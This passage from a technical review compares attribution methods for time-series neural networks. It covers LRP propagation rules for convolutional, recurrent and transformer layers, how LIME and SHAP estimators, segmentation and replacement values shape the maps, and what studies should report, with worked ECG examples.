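| Basic | 4 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.5 | 3.2 | −2.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.5 | 2.67 | −1.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 3.2 | −2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

With α = 1 and β = 0 in every layer, a map of a positive logit contains no negative relevance, so, like a Grad-CAM map, it does not show evidence against the class.

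C receives no relevance in any row. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, point out that under most LRP rules the relevance of a time step has the form xᵢcᵢ, its amplitude times some factor. They use this to convert relevance over time into relevance over frequencies.

### Rules for the first layer

The gamma and alpha-beta rules assume inputs that are zero or positive. This holds for the hidden layers of a ReLU network, but the input signal usually has both positive and negative values, so the lowest layer has its own rules.

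The squared-weight rule divides each unit's relevance in proportion to wᵢⱼ² and ignores the amplitude. In the example, A would receive 1.33 and B and C 0.33 each. A flat stretch of the signal can therefore receive relevance, but each filter divides relevance among the leads in the same proportions at every moment of every recording, because the proportions depend only on the weights.

The bounded-input rule, or zᴮ-rule, requires a lowest possible value l and a highest possible value h for the input. It replaces the contribution xᵢwᵢⱼ with (xᵢ − l)wᵢⱼ when the weight is positive and with (xᵢ − h)wᵢⱼ when it is negative. Both terms are non-negative, so each input's share of unit j's relevance has the same sign as that relevance.

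Samek and colleagues list this rule for pixels, which have natural limits such as 0 and 255. A normalised ECG has no such limits. Bounds of −3 and 3 would give A, B and C shares of 1.54, 0 and 0.46, while bounds of −10 and 10 would give them 1.17, 0.34 and 0.49. If the software takes the bounds from the data, a single large artefact could make the shares more even and change the map of the whole recording.

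Another rule, the flat rule, divides a unit's relevance equally among its inputs. A first-layer filter that covers seven time steps of 12 leads has 84 inputs, so each gets 1/84 of the relevance. The resulting map shows when the evidence occurred, blurred over the filter's length, but not which lead it came from.

### Combining the rules in one network

Samek and colleagues recommend the epsilon rule for the fully connected layers and the top convolutional layers, the gamma or alpha-beta rule for the lower convolutional layers, and one of the special rules for the first layer. On the four-layer ECG network, this could mean using the epsilon rule for the final linear layer and layer 4, the gamma rule for layers 3 and 2, and the squared-weight rule for layer 1.

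Their explanation for this order comes from deep Taylor decomposition, a theory that treats each rule as a comparison between the actual activations and a reference point at which the unit would have no relevance. The basic rule uses a reference point with all activations at or near zero, which is far from anything that occurs in real data. The epsilon and gamma rules use reference points closer to the actual activations, so they bring in fewer irrelevant factors.

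Other layers need fewer decisions. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal weights, so the same rules apply. For max pooling, LRP can assign all the relevance to the largest value. Users generally merge batch normalisation, which rescales activations with constants from training, into the neighbouring convolution before running LRP.

Recommendations for choosing propagation rules come mostly from image classifiers. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Samek and colleagues suggest starting with α = 1 and β = 0 in every hidden layer, because this setting has no free parameter. They also note that it tends to highlight too much on typical image classifiers, and that the epsilon rule worked well on a convolutional network for text. A one-dimensional signal network may well need a different combination of rules, so it makes sense to compare the maps from at least two.

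### Keeping the sign and dropping the size

A tall spike has a large xᵢ, so it gets high relevance even if the factor cᵢ is modest. The SIGN variant replaces xᵢ with its sign, +1 or −1, and keeps cᵢ. It works with any method that ends by multiplying by the input, including gradient times input and LRP with the epsilon rule.

Suppose cᵢ is 2 both at the peak of a heartbeat, where the amplitude is 1.5, and in the quiet stretch after it, where the amplitude is 0.1. The epsilon rule then gives a relevance of 3 to the peak and 0.2 to the quiet stretch, while SIGN gives 2 to both.

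Gumpfer and colleagues introduced SIGN in a 2023 paper on images. *Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026) tested it on heartbeats and found that its maps follow amplitude much less closely than those of ordinary LRP.

The variant gives up conservation, so its scores no longer add up to the logit and cannot be read as shares of it. They are closer to relevance per unit of amplitude. Their sign also depends on where zero lies. If a recording's baseline drifts from slightly above zero to slightly below, the scores change from positive to negative even when the network's behaviour is the same. Small measurement noise around zero can also flip the sign repeatedly. Removing the drift before computing the map helps if the network also receives the cleaned signal.

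### Recurrent networks

The rules above can handle the sums in an LSTM but not the products. At each time step, the cell state is cₜ = iₜzₜ + fₜcₜ₋₁. The cell input zₜ carries the new information, the input gate iₜ controls how much of it to add, and the forget gate fₜ controls how much of the old state to keep. Gates are sigmoid units with values between 0 and 1. A third product, with the output gate, turns the cell state into the hidden state.

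Four rules have competed for dividing relevance between a gate and the signal that it multiplies:

| Rule | The gate receives | The signal receives |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all (LRP-all) | Nothing | Everything |
| Proportional (LRP-prop) | A share in proportion to its value | A share in proportion to its value |
| Absolute (LRP-abs) | A share in proportion to its absolute value | A share in proportion to its absolute value |
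| Equal (LRP-half) | Half | Half |

Arras and colleagues argue for signal-take-all because a gate regulates information, like a connection weight that changes over time, and carries none itself. They also derive the rule from deep Taylor decomposition. The product of a sigmoid gate and a tanh signal is zero only where the signal is zero, since a sigmoid never reaches zero. The nearest reference point therefore keeps the gate fixed and changes only the signal, so the signal receives all the relevance. The derivation is exact if the signal uses ReLU. For tanh it is approximate, and the error is negligible while the unit is in its nearly linear range but matters once the unit saturates.

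Suppose that at one time step the cell state is 2, of which 1.5 comes from the previous cell state and 0.5 from the new input, and its relevance is 4. Splitting the relevance in proportion to these contributions gives 3 and 1. The signal-take-all rule assigns the 3 to the previous cell state, the 1 to the cell input and nothing to either gate. The epsilon rule then divides the 1 among the 12 leads at that time step, the previous hidden state and the bias. The calculation then repeats at the previous time step.

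The forget gate scales down the old state and its relevance at each step. If the gate stays at 0.95, an input from 100 steps (one second) earlier keeps only 0.6% of the relevance that an equally strong recent input gets. Arras and colleagues conclude that only the few most recent time steps receive relevance unless the gate is at or near 1. The cell state discounts the old input by exactly the same factor, so the fading is not a flaw of LRP. Their simplified calculation, however, leaves out the relevance that travels back through the hidden state.

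To compare the rules, Arras and colleagues scored the words in 1,849 film-review sentences and removed up to five words from each in order of relevance. The other product rules did hardly better than removing words at random, while signal-take-all was among the best methods. In a second test, which is closer to a time series, they trained LSTMs with one memory cell to add two numbers hidden in a sequence of up to 14 steps. The relevance from signal-take-all correlated almost perfectly with the two numbers.

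Neither test shows how much relevance a gate should get when it carries the evidence. The addition task usually has separate markers for the numbers to add, but Arras and colleagues removed them because it is unclear how much relevance a marker should get. The same question arises for atrial fibrillation. If an LSTM opens a gate only when the interval between two beats is irregular, the gate has detected the evidence, but signal-take-all gives the relevance to the amplitude that passes through at that moment.

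The appropriate way to divide relevance between gate and signal may also differ for unusual LSTMs. A chapter by Arras and colleagues shows that a different division is appropriate when both the gate and the signal use sigmoids. They also propose LSTM variants that are easier to explain, with the forget gate fixed at 1, positive cell inputs and the external signal connected only to the cell input. These variants require training a new network, so they don't help a hospital that already has one.

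GRUs have the same kind of gated products as LSTMs, and *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) reports that researchers have applied signal-take-all to both. Researchers have also applied the rule to clinical data and, in *XNAP*, to logs of business events, but much of the evidence for it comes from text.

### Transformers

Attention multiplies a table of attention weights by the values, and both depend on the signal. The network computes the weights by comparing queries with keys (two learned projections of each token) and applying softmax. The values are a third projection of each token, and the output for each token is their weighted sum.

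Gradient times input counts the product of two variables twice. For y = a · v, it assigns a · v to a and another a · v to v, which adds up to 2y. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's features and divides by their standard deviation, so scaling all the inputs by the same positive factor leaves the output unchanged. Gradient times input therefore adds up to zero across the inputs, and the total relevance is lost.

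The simplest remedy is to treat the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants. The remaining operations are then linear, so the epsilon rule again conserves relevance, apart from what the biases and ε absorb. This resembles the signal-take-all rule, with the attention weights as the gate. The resulting map shows which values the network used but not why it attended to them.

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) also passes relevance through the attention weights. It splits the relevance of each product of an attention weight and a value equally between the two, so that none is counted twice. It then passes the attention weight's share back through a linear approximation of softmax to the queries and keys. Relevance passes through layer normalisation unchanged.

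*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early versions of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the feed-forward blocks between them.

Relevance can also be lost at the position codes. In the simplest design, the network adds a position vector Pᵢ to each token's content vector Eᵢ before the first block. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) prove that ignoring the position part violates conservation. Their method, PA-LRP, uses the epsilon rule to divide the relevance between content and position. If a feature has a content value of 0.3, a position value of 0.9 and a relevance of 2, content gets 0.5 and position gets 1.5.

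Many newer transformers use rotary position encodings, which rotate the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on position. PA-LRP passes relevance back to the rotation in each layer and adds up the results. The final step keeps only positive contributions, so the map cannot show evidence against a class.

Bakish and colleagues report that PA-LRP outperformed AttnLRP on text and images, but they did not test it on time series. It could matter there because a transformer that detects uneven heartbeats has to use the distance between beats, and part of the relevance may go to the position encodings instead of the amplitudes.

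*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies attention-aware LRP to time series. It trains transformers to forecast, explains a single predicted number, and averages the absolute relevance of each input over many examples to estimate which past values drive the forecast. This differs from explaining one patient's recording, and because it uses absolute values, the average does not distinguish inputs that raise the forecast from inputs that lower it.

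That work computes LRP as the input times a modified gradient, in a single backward pass. The software only has to change the local derivative at each nonlinear step, which is much easier than writing a separate LRP function for each layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) automates more of the process with DynamicLRP, a method that runs on the graph of elementary operations recorded during the forward pass. Each node in the graph passes on relevance only after it has received all of its own. DynamicLRP could help with time-series networks that mix convolution, recurrence and attention, though the user still has to choose a rule for each operation.

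### What to report

Readers can't repeat an LRP calculation unless the study states which rule it used. In the small worked example, the relevance of A ranges from 1.17 to 4 depending on the rule, and the relevance of B is negative under some rules and zero or positive under others. These differences multiply over several layers. Sarpong and Commey want every attribution study to state its conservation rule, among other choices.

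Some papers report their propagation rules well. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, gives the formula for its final layer with ε = 1 and names the alpha-beta rule for its convolutional layers. The value of ε matters because its effect depends on the scale of the activations. Arras and colleagues used 0.001 for most of their LSTM maps but needed 0.2 to keep the proportional gate rule numerically stable. Gumpfer and colleagues used half the standard deviation of the input, so their ε varies between recordings.

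For the ECG network, a complete description could look like this:

| Choice | Example entry | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Output explained | Logit of atrial fibrillation minus logit of normal | Whether evidence shared by both classes appears |
| Final linear layer and layer 4 | Epsilon rule, ε = 0.001 | Sparsity, and how much relevance disappears |
| Layers 2 and 3 | Gamma rule, γ = 0.25 | Noise, and the strength of negative relevance |
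| α and β, if used | Values, with the condition α − β = 1 | Sign and total of the relevance |
| Layer 1 | Squared-weight rule | Whether flat stretches can receive relevance |
| Biases | Keep their share | Total, and relevance in zero-padded parts |
| Pooling and batch normalisation | Average pooling as a linear layer, normalisation merged into the convolutions | Division of relevance within a block |
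| Gates, attention, layer normalisation, position codes | None in this network | Everything, if the network has them |
| Processing after the backward pass | Signs kept, leads separate, one colour scale | Whether opposite scores cancel or vanish |
| Sum of the map | 1.9, for a score of 2 | Whether the map accounts for the score |

Summing relevance over the leads of an ECG needs care because positive and negative values can cancel. Arras and colleagues sum the relevance over all input dimensions to get one value per time step. This is sensible for words, since the individual dimensions of a word's vector mean nothing to a reader. On an ECG, a relevance of 0.5 in one lead and −0.5 in another would add up to zero, so the map would show nothing at a moment when both leads mattered.

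## Computing LIME and SHAP on a sequence model

LIME and most versions of SHAP do not need access to a network's layers, so they work on any architecture and require no propagation rules. Instead, the user has to decide how to divide the signal, what to replace the masked parts with and how many times to run the network.

### The shared procedure

LIME and Kernel SHAP run the network on many copies of a recording with random segments hidden, then fit an additive model to the class scores. For a recording with m segments, v(S) is the class score when only the segments in the subset S are visible. The additive model is g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if segment i is visible and 0 if hidden. The coefficient φᵢ is the relevance of segment i.

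Each coefficient measures a segment against whatever took its place, so the choice of replacement value affects the whole map.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that LIME and SHAP fit this model with the same squared-error loss but differ in how much weight they give each subset.

### LIME's weighted regression

LIME chooses the coefficients that minimise

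Σ π(z) · (v(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

The sum runs over the sampled copies. D is the distance between a copy and the original recording, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ribeiro and colleagues draw each copy by randomly choosing how many segments stay visible and then which ones.

The penalty Ω allows at most K segments to have a nonzero score. The software selects them with lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refits the selected ones by ordinary least squares. With 20 segments and K = 10, half of the trace stays blank by design, even though the segment ranked eleventh may matter almost as much as the tenth.

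The kernel width can change the scores a lot. An irregular rhythm takes at least three beats to recognise, so suppose that a network gives atrial fibrillation a score of 2 when three particular segments are all visible, and 0 when any of them is hidden. Let D² be the number of hidden segments, leave out the penalty, and fit the regression to all eight subsets. The three segments play the same role, so they get equal scores:

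| Kernel width | Score of each segment | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Very wide (all copies count equally) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| σ = 1 | 1.07 | 3.2 |
| Very narrow | Close to 2 | Close to 6 |

The narrow kernel gives almost all the weight to copies with one hidden segment, and hiding any one segment lowers the score by the full 2 points. None of the coefficient sums equals the score of 2, because LIME doesn't require them to match. The coefficients are slopes of a local approximation, so they can't be read as shares of the output.

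### How a regression returns Shapley values

The Shapley value of segment i is

φᵢ = Σ [s! (m − s − 1)! / m!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every subset S without segment i, and s is the number of segments in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the segments in S come before i. In the example, the score rises from 0 to 2 when the last of the three segments becomes visible. Each segment comes last in a third of the orderings, so each gets about 0.67, and the three values add up to 2.

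Lundberg and Lee prove that LIME's regression returns exactly these values if it drops the penalty, uses every subset and weights each subset by

π(S) = (m − 1) / [C(m, s) · s · (m − s)]

where C(m, s) is the number of subsets of size s. This is Kernel SHAP. The weight is infinite when all segments are hidden or all are visible, which amounts to two constraints: φ₀ must equal v(∅), the score with everything hidden, and the φᵢ must add up to v(all) − v(∅).

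*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) divides the weights by their total Q to get probabilities p(S) = π(S)/Q, and the proof can use the same form of the problem.

1. Setting the derivatives to zero gives one equation per segment, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼφⱼ = bᵢ − λ. Here Aᵢⱼ is the probability that segments i and j are both visible, bᵢ is the average of zᵢ · (v(S) − v(∅)), and λ is a constant that comes from the constraint on the sum.
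2. The weights depend only on subset size, so Aᵢⱼ has the same value a for every pair of different segments. Aᵢᵢ is ½, because a subset and its opposite are equally likely. Subtracting the equation for j from the one for i gives (½ − a)(φᵢ − φⱼ) = bᵢ − bⱼ.
3. In bᵢ − bⱼ, the subsets that contain both segments or neither cancel. What remains is a sum over the subsets S that contain neither, with terms p · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})], where p = (m − 1) · s! (m − s − 2)! / (m! · Q).
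4. The factor ½ − a works out to (m − 1)/(m · Q). Dividing by it leaves the weight s! (m − s − 2)! / (m − 1)! on each difference.
5. Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the formula for i gives the same sum with the same weights. The regression and the Shapley formula therefore agree on every difference between two segments. They also agree on the total, so they agree on every score.

LIME uses different kernel weights in step 3, and adding a penalty would change the equations in step 1. Covert and Lee note that the original SHAP software also allows a penalty, so a map labelled Kernel SHAP isn't always an estimate of exact Shapley values.

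The SHAP kernel gives the most weight to very small and very large subsets of segments. With 20 segments, about 15% of the draws leave one segment visible, another 15% hide just one, and only 3% show exactly ten. Leaving one segment visible measures what it contributes alone, and hiding just one measures what it adds to all the others. LIME gives the least weight to copies with nearly everything hidden.

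### Why hiding single time steps fails

Consider a one-channel series of 2,000 time steps and a budget of 500 model runs. If each time step is its own unit, there are 2^2,000 subsets, or about 10^602. No computer could run them all, but sampling would still work if 500 runs were enough to determine the scores. They are not, as the third and fourth columns show:

| Units | Possible subsets | Unknown scores, given their sum | Runs per unknown |
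|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 single time steps | About 10^602 | 1,999 | 0.25 |
| 200 segments of 10 steps | About 10^60 | 199 | 2.5 |
| 20 segments of 100 steps | 1,048,576 | 19 | 26 |
| 10 segments of 200 steps | 1,024 | 9 | 56 |

With 500 equations and 1,999 unknowns, infinitely many maps can fit the runs perfectly, and the solver or the penalty determines which one results. Each step's contribution is also tiny. It would be 0.001 if the steps shared a class score of 2 evenly, far less than the changes caused by the hundreds of other steps that appear and disappear with it.

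With 10 segments, the user can run all 1,024 subsets and get exact Shapley values. With 20 segments, 500 runs cover only 0.05% of the subsets, but they still provide 26 runs for each unknown, so the low coverage is much less serious than it sounds.

Mujkanovic (2019) applied Kernel SHAP to slices of a series in a bachelor's thesis, *Explaining the Predictions of Any Time Series Classifier*, and also warns that fitting many coefficients to a few thousand runs gives noisy, overfitted results. For comparison, Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 copies per image when they scored single pixels of small pictures of handwritten digits.

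### Where to cut the signal

Longer segments give more stable scores but can mislead readers about timing. Mujkanovic gives the example of a series where only two short rising slopes matter. With long segments, the explanation marks long stretches around the slopes as important, and the plot doesn't show that most of each stretch is irrelevant. His experiments used segments of about five time steps and 10,000 copies per explanation. With those settings, a 2,000-step series would have 400 unknowns and 25 copies for each.

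Units that are too coarse can also make different models look alike. Mujkanovic compared the maps of seven classifiers on 114 datasets, using either time slices or frequency bands as units. He hid each band by filtering it out of the signal. The median correlation between the maps of a deep residual network and those of a time series forest (a classifier built on decision trees) was 6% with time slices and 54% with frequency bands. He suspects the higher correlation is an artefact, because most of the information was in the lowest frequencies and too few bands covered them.

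Frequency bands are still useful when a network responds to an oscillation rather than to a wave at a particular moment. Removing a spike also changes the trace's frequencies, so a time-slice map can highlight the spike even when the network used the frequencies. *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) offers statistics of the whole series as a third kind of unit.

The most systematic comparison of ways to cut a series dates from September 2025. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, tested eight of them on five datasets:

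| Dataset | Signal | Channels | Time steps | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GunPoint | Hand position while drawing or pointing a gun | 1 | 150 | 2 |
| MilitaryPress | Joint heights during a strength exercise | 8 | 161 | 4 |
| UWAVE | Hand acceleration during gestures | 3 | 315 | 8 |
| EOG | Electrical signals from eye movement | 2 | 1,250 | 12 |
| KeplerLightCurves | Brightness of stars | 1 | 4,767 | 7 |

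The four classifiers were ResNet, a deep residual network; MiniRocket, which applies many fixed filters and then a linear model; QUANT, which feeds quantiles of intervals to decision trees; and a random forest. Only ResNet is a deep network, so the results apply only partly to deep models.

Equal-length segmentation simply divides the series into n parts. The other seven methods look for places where the signal changes:

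- ClaSP tries each possible split and trains a classifier to tell the two sides apart.
- Information gain segmentation picks the splits that reduce entropy most.
- Greedy Gaussian segmentation models each segment as draws from its own Gaussian distribution.
- NNSegment looks for neighbouring windows whose closest matches lie in different parts of the series.
- Binary segmentation splits the series repeatedly at the most significant change.
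- Bottom-up segmentation starts with many small pieces and merges them.
- Kernel change-point detection transforms the series and looks for shifts in its mean.

Papadeas and colleagues scored the maps with two families of deletion tests. For most pairs of dataset and classifier, neither the segmentation method nor the replacement value made much difference. Equal-length segments matched or beat the alternatives in most cases, and they take almost no computation.

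The main exception was ResNet on the star data, where binary, information gain and greedy Gaussian segmentation produced very uneven segments. These three did worse than the others when the test replaced values with random noise and SHAP used zeros, but better when the test used the overall mean. Since the ranking depends on the test's replacement values, it is weak evidence of which segmentation is best for that network.

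Replacing hidden segments with zeros usually gave similar results to replacing them with the training-set average at each time step. For MiniRocket, the average did better on GunPoint and MilitaryPress by one test. By the other, zeros did better on GunPoint and the results on MilitaryPress were mixed. Papadeas and colleagues favour the average overall. In preliminary runs, using several random training series was slightly better but took much more computation.

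They also divided each segment's score by its length to get a score for each time step. The usual practice gives every time step the full score of its segment, which favours long segments. Suppose a segment of 400 steps has a score of 0.4 and one of 20 steps has a score of 0.2. Copying the scores makes each step of the long segment look twice as important. Dividing by length gives 0.001 per step in the long segment and 0.01 in the short one, so steps in the short segment score higher, and the step scores add up to the segment's score. This correction improved the test results in most cases, especially on EOG and the star data. It makes almost no difference when the segments have equal lengths.

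The paper concludes that the number of segments matters more than how the software places them. The arithmetic above makes this plausible, but the reported experiments vary the cutting method, the SHAP replacement value and the test's replacement values, not the number of segments. For an ECG, it makes sense to use equal segments with the average as the replacement, then repeat the calculation with the edges shifted by half a segment. If the highlighted area moves with the edges, the map is not reliable at that resolution.

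### Different estimators with the name SHAP

Two studies that both report "SHAP values" may have used quite different calculations.

Shapley sampling draws a random order of the segments, hides them all, then restores them one at a time in that order. A segment's score is the average change in the output when that segment is restored. With 20 segments, each order takes 19 new model runs, since the fully hidden and fully visible copies are the same for every order. 500 runs are enough for 26 orders. Papadeas and colleagues used this estimator.

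Kernel SHAP uses each run to estimate all the scores at once. Covert and Lee improved it with paired sampling, which matches each copy that shows some segments and hides the rest with its opposite. On four tabular datasets, ordinary Kernel SHAP needed about nine times as many samples on average as the paired version to reach the same accuracy. *Shapley Values* (2025) analyses the paired version mathematically and finds very accurate average estimates from 256 samples in its example.

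Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. If a ReLU's input rises from −1 on the reference to 3 on the recording, its output rises from 0 to 3. The multiplier, which is the change in output divided by the change in input, is 3/4, although the gradient at the recording is 1. Deep SHAP passes these multipliers backward through the network by the chain rule. They give exact Shapley values for simple components, but their product only approximates the Shapley values of the whole network. Lundberg and Lee note that LRP corresponds to DeepLIFT with all reference activations set to zero.

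GradientSHAP picks a random replacement series and a random point on the straight line between it and the recording. It computes the gradient there, multiplies it by the difference between the recording and the replacement, and averages over many draws. The average converges to a different quantity from the Shapley value. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 2, and both replacement values are zero. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, since the output stays at zero until both inputs are present. Along the straight line the first input is always smaller, so GradientSHAP gives it 1 and the second input 0.

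The versions made for sequences differ mainly in the unit they score:

| Method | Unit |
|---|---|
| TimeSHAP | Time steps, channels, or selected single values |
| SequenceSHAP | Stretches of time, the same for all channels |
| WindowSHAP | Fixed time windows |
| TSHAP | Sliding time windows |
| ShaTS | Groups that the user defines in advance, such as one sensor |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | A group of related channels during one stretch of time |

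*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) explains a recurrent network that detects bank account takeovers from a customer's history of logins, payments and settings changes. It hides whole columns of the input grid to score events and whole rows to score features. On a 12-lead ECG, hiding rows would give one score per lead, so there would be only 12 units to score.

The median history had about 139 events, so TimeSHAP first shortens each sequence. It splits the sequence into an old part and a recent part and computes their exact Shapley values from the four possible subsets. The split moves back in time until the old part's Shapley value falls below a threshold, and the old events then count as one unit. With a threshold of 0.025, the median length fell to 14 events. The budget of 32,000 samples then allowed an exact calculation for 58.3% of the sequences, up from 10%.

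Shortening the sequences also made the scores more stable. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of a score was 1.71 times its mean on the full sequences, 0.98 times at the chosen threshold and 0.68 times at the highest one. This ratio can be large even when scores vary little if the average score is near zero, as it was for most old events.

In one flagged sequence of 286 events, the current transaction contributed only 0.001 to a score of 0.84, while a change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. The pruning works in such cases because old events rarely matter in fraud detection. In an ECG, however, an abnormal beat in the first second can matter as much as one in the last.

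*ShaTS* (2025) groups the inputs before computing any scores. For an industrial system with 44 sensors and actuators, it computes 44 scores however long the time window is. As the windows grew, its runtime stayed nearly constant, while scoring every value with ordinary SHAP and adding up the results soon took more than one second per window, the limit for real-time use. Grouping by sensor, however, doesn't show when something happened.

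*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) chooses the groups from the data. It measures statistical dependence between channels, clusters the dependent ones and then splits each group into segments where its distribution changes over time. On ten-second ECGs it put the 12 leads into eight groups, for example V2 with V3 and V4 with V5. Each segment had to be at least 100 time steps long, so a recording could have at most 80 units instead of 12,000. But 100 time steps is one second, longer than a normal heartbeat, so the map cannot show which wave within a beat mattered.

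Runtimes are hard to compare when methods divide the input into different numbers of units. On electricity transformer data, GroupSegment-SHAP took 0.47 seconds per sample at its largest budget and TimeSHAP took 2.0 seconds. Kernel SHAP on single values took 0.03 seconds, but its budget was far too small for the 896 values in each window.

### Explaining forecasts

A forecaster that predicts the next 168 hours returns all 168 values in each run, so the same masked copies of the input can be used for every forecast hour. Only the final regression or averaging must be repeated. Making a separate map for each hour therefore needs almost no extra computation, but the user then has 168 maps to read.

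When each unit is a single value, SHAP can need millions of model calls. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, forecast electricity demand in south-western Germany from the past week's demand, temperature, rainfall and calendar data, a total of 2,184 hourly values. The Permutation Explainer, the SHAP software's version of Shapley sampling, went through ten orderings of these values in both directions and filled in the hidden values with 100 random samples each time. One explanation took 4,368,000 model calls and about eight minutes.

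Hertel and colleagues then reduced the inputs to 13 groups: seven for the past week's demand, one per day, and six for the other series. Random sampling with these groups took 26,000 calls and 3.5 seconds. Their model, SHAPformer, uses no replacement values. It removes a group by setting the group's attention scores to minus infinity before softmax, which makes its attention weights exactly zero. During training, each group has a 50% chance of being hidden, so the network learns to forecast from any subset.

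SHAPformer evaluates all 8,192 subsets of the 13 groups in 0.6 seconds. It uses Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that first assigns credit to sets of related groups and then divides it within each set. Past demand, for example, gets one share, which is then divided among its seven days. SHAPformer's forecasts were almost as accurate as those of an ordinary transformer, with an error of 265.9 megawatts against 263.1, but training took much longer.

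The scores for each forecast hour showed patterns that a single map would hide. Past demand raised the weekday predictions in a forecast starting on 1 December 2019, but lowered the predictions for the third to seventh days in one starting on 17 December. The holiday input raised predictions on ordinary December weekdays, which suggests that the model had learned to predict low demand in December unless this input indicated a working day.

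SHAPformer has to be trained from scratch, so it cannot explain a forecaster already in use. According to its own SHAP maps, the ordinary transformer relied more on the hour and the day of the week and much less on past demand than SHAPformer did, though the two were about equally accurate. Hertel and colleagues call their values exact because they cover every subset, but hiding a past day's demand also hides that day's temperature and calendar data, which they assume has a negligible effect. The method becomes impractical with many more groups, since each additional group doubles the number of subsets.

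*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extends TimeSHAP to networks that make a new prediction at every time step of an intensive care stay. It explains each prediction with scores computed from the data up to that moment.

*NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) produces a grid of past time steps by forecast steps. On weather data, its grid was smooth and TimeSHAP's was fragmented. Depending on the dataset, NVExplain took 2 to 15 seconds and TimeSHAP took 20 to 159 seconds. But the smoothness is weak evidence for the method. NVExplain measures how much the network's hidden representation changes over time and multiplies this by a preset exponential decay for each forecast step. The differences between forecast steps therefore come from that decay, whatever the network does.

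### Unstable maps and the cost of stable ones

LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP can give a different map on each run. Ribeiro and colleagues expected LIME to be fairly robust to sampling noise because copies far from the original input get little weight. But *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) later demonstrated several sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations, and Covert and Lee cite research showing high variance when there are too few samples.

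The noise can easily change which segment looks most important. Suppose two segments have true scores of 0.30 and 0.25, and each estimate varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. The weaker segment then ranks higher in about four out of ten runs. LIME's limit of K segments makes changes in rank more visible. With K = 10, a segment that drops from tenth to eleventh place goes from coloured to blank. Fixing the random seed makes the map repeatable, but another seed could still give a different map.

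Han and colleagues identify overfitting as a further problem. To their knowledge, LIME software doesn't test the fitted model on held-out data, although this is standard practice in machine learning. Holding out a fifth of the copies and testing the additive model on them would show whether it predicts the network's output at all. Kernel SHAP's regression forces the scores to add up to the output even after 30 runs, when the individual scores may be badly wrong, so checking the sum is not enough.

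For Kernel SHAP, Covert and Lee propose stopping when the largest standard deviation of the estimated scores falls below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so halving the standard deviation takes four times as many runs. If the largest standard deviation is 0.2 after 500 runs and the gap is 2, reaching 1% takes 50,000 runs. Paired sampling and using fewer segments both reduce the number of runs needed.

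Some variants of LIME are designed to be more stable. *C-SHAP for time series* (2025) cites one from 2024 called SEGAL, which combines a generative model with adaptive weighting to explain time-series classifiers. LIME and SHAP explanations can also fluctuate when the input changes slightly, according to earlier research that Mujkanovic cites, and repeated runs on the same recording would not reveal this.

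Suppose a hospital wants maps for 10,000 ECGs and its network can process 1,000 recordings per second. With 20 segments and 500 runs per recording, the job takes about 83 minutes, and with 50,000 runs per recording it takes almost six days. Shapley sampling on all 12,000 single values, with only ten random orders, needs about 120,000 runs per recording and would take two weeks. Filling the hidden parts with 100 random training series instead of one average would multiply each of these times by 100.

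## How assumptions about the input change the result

The maps from Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and LRP depend on assumptions about what a missing value looks like, what a large value means, whether one part of a signal can change without the rest, and whether time is the right axis for the map.

### What stands in for a missing value

LIME, Kernel SHAP and Shapley sampling fill each hidden segment with a replacement value. Deep SHAP and GradientSHAP compare the recording with one or more replacement series. LRP has no such setting, but most of its rules assign no relevance to an input of zero, so zero acts as a fixed replacement value. Grad-CAM needs no replacement signal.

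In a signal, zero is often a real measurement, though in some tables and images it can reasonably represent missing information. For example, the ST segment of an ECG, between the main spike and the next broad wave, normally lies close to zero, and doctors check whether it does. Suppose a network classifies a recording as normal partly because this segment is flat. If LIME and SHAP replace the segment with zeros, the input barely changes, so they give it a score near zero even though the network depends on it.

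*Explanation Space* (Rezaei and Liu, 2024) describes another problem, caused by normalisation. Many datasets z-normalise each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose an appliance draws 2,000 watts for one hour a day and nothing for the other 23. After z-normalisation, "off" becomes −0.21 and "on" becomes 4.8. Zero now corresponds to 83 watts, a level at which the appliance never runs. All 23 idle hours now have non-zero values, so they can all receive relevance. The paper includes a map of an appliance recording that shows this kind of stray relevance where nothing happens.

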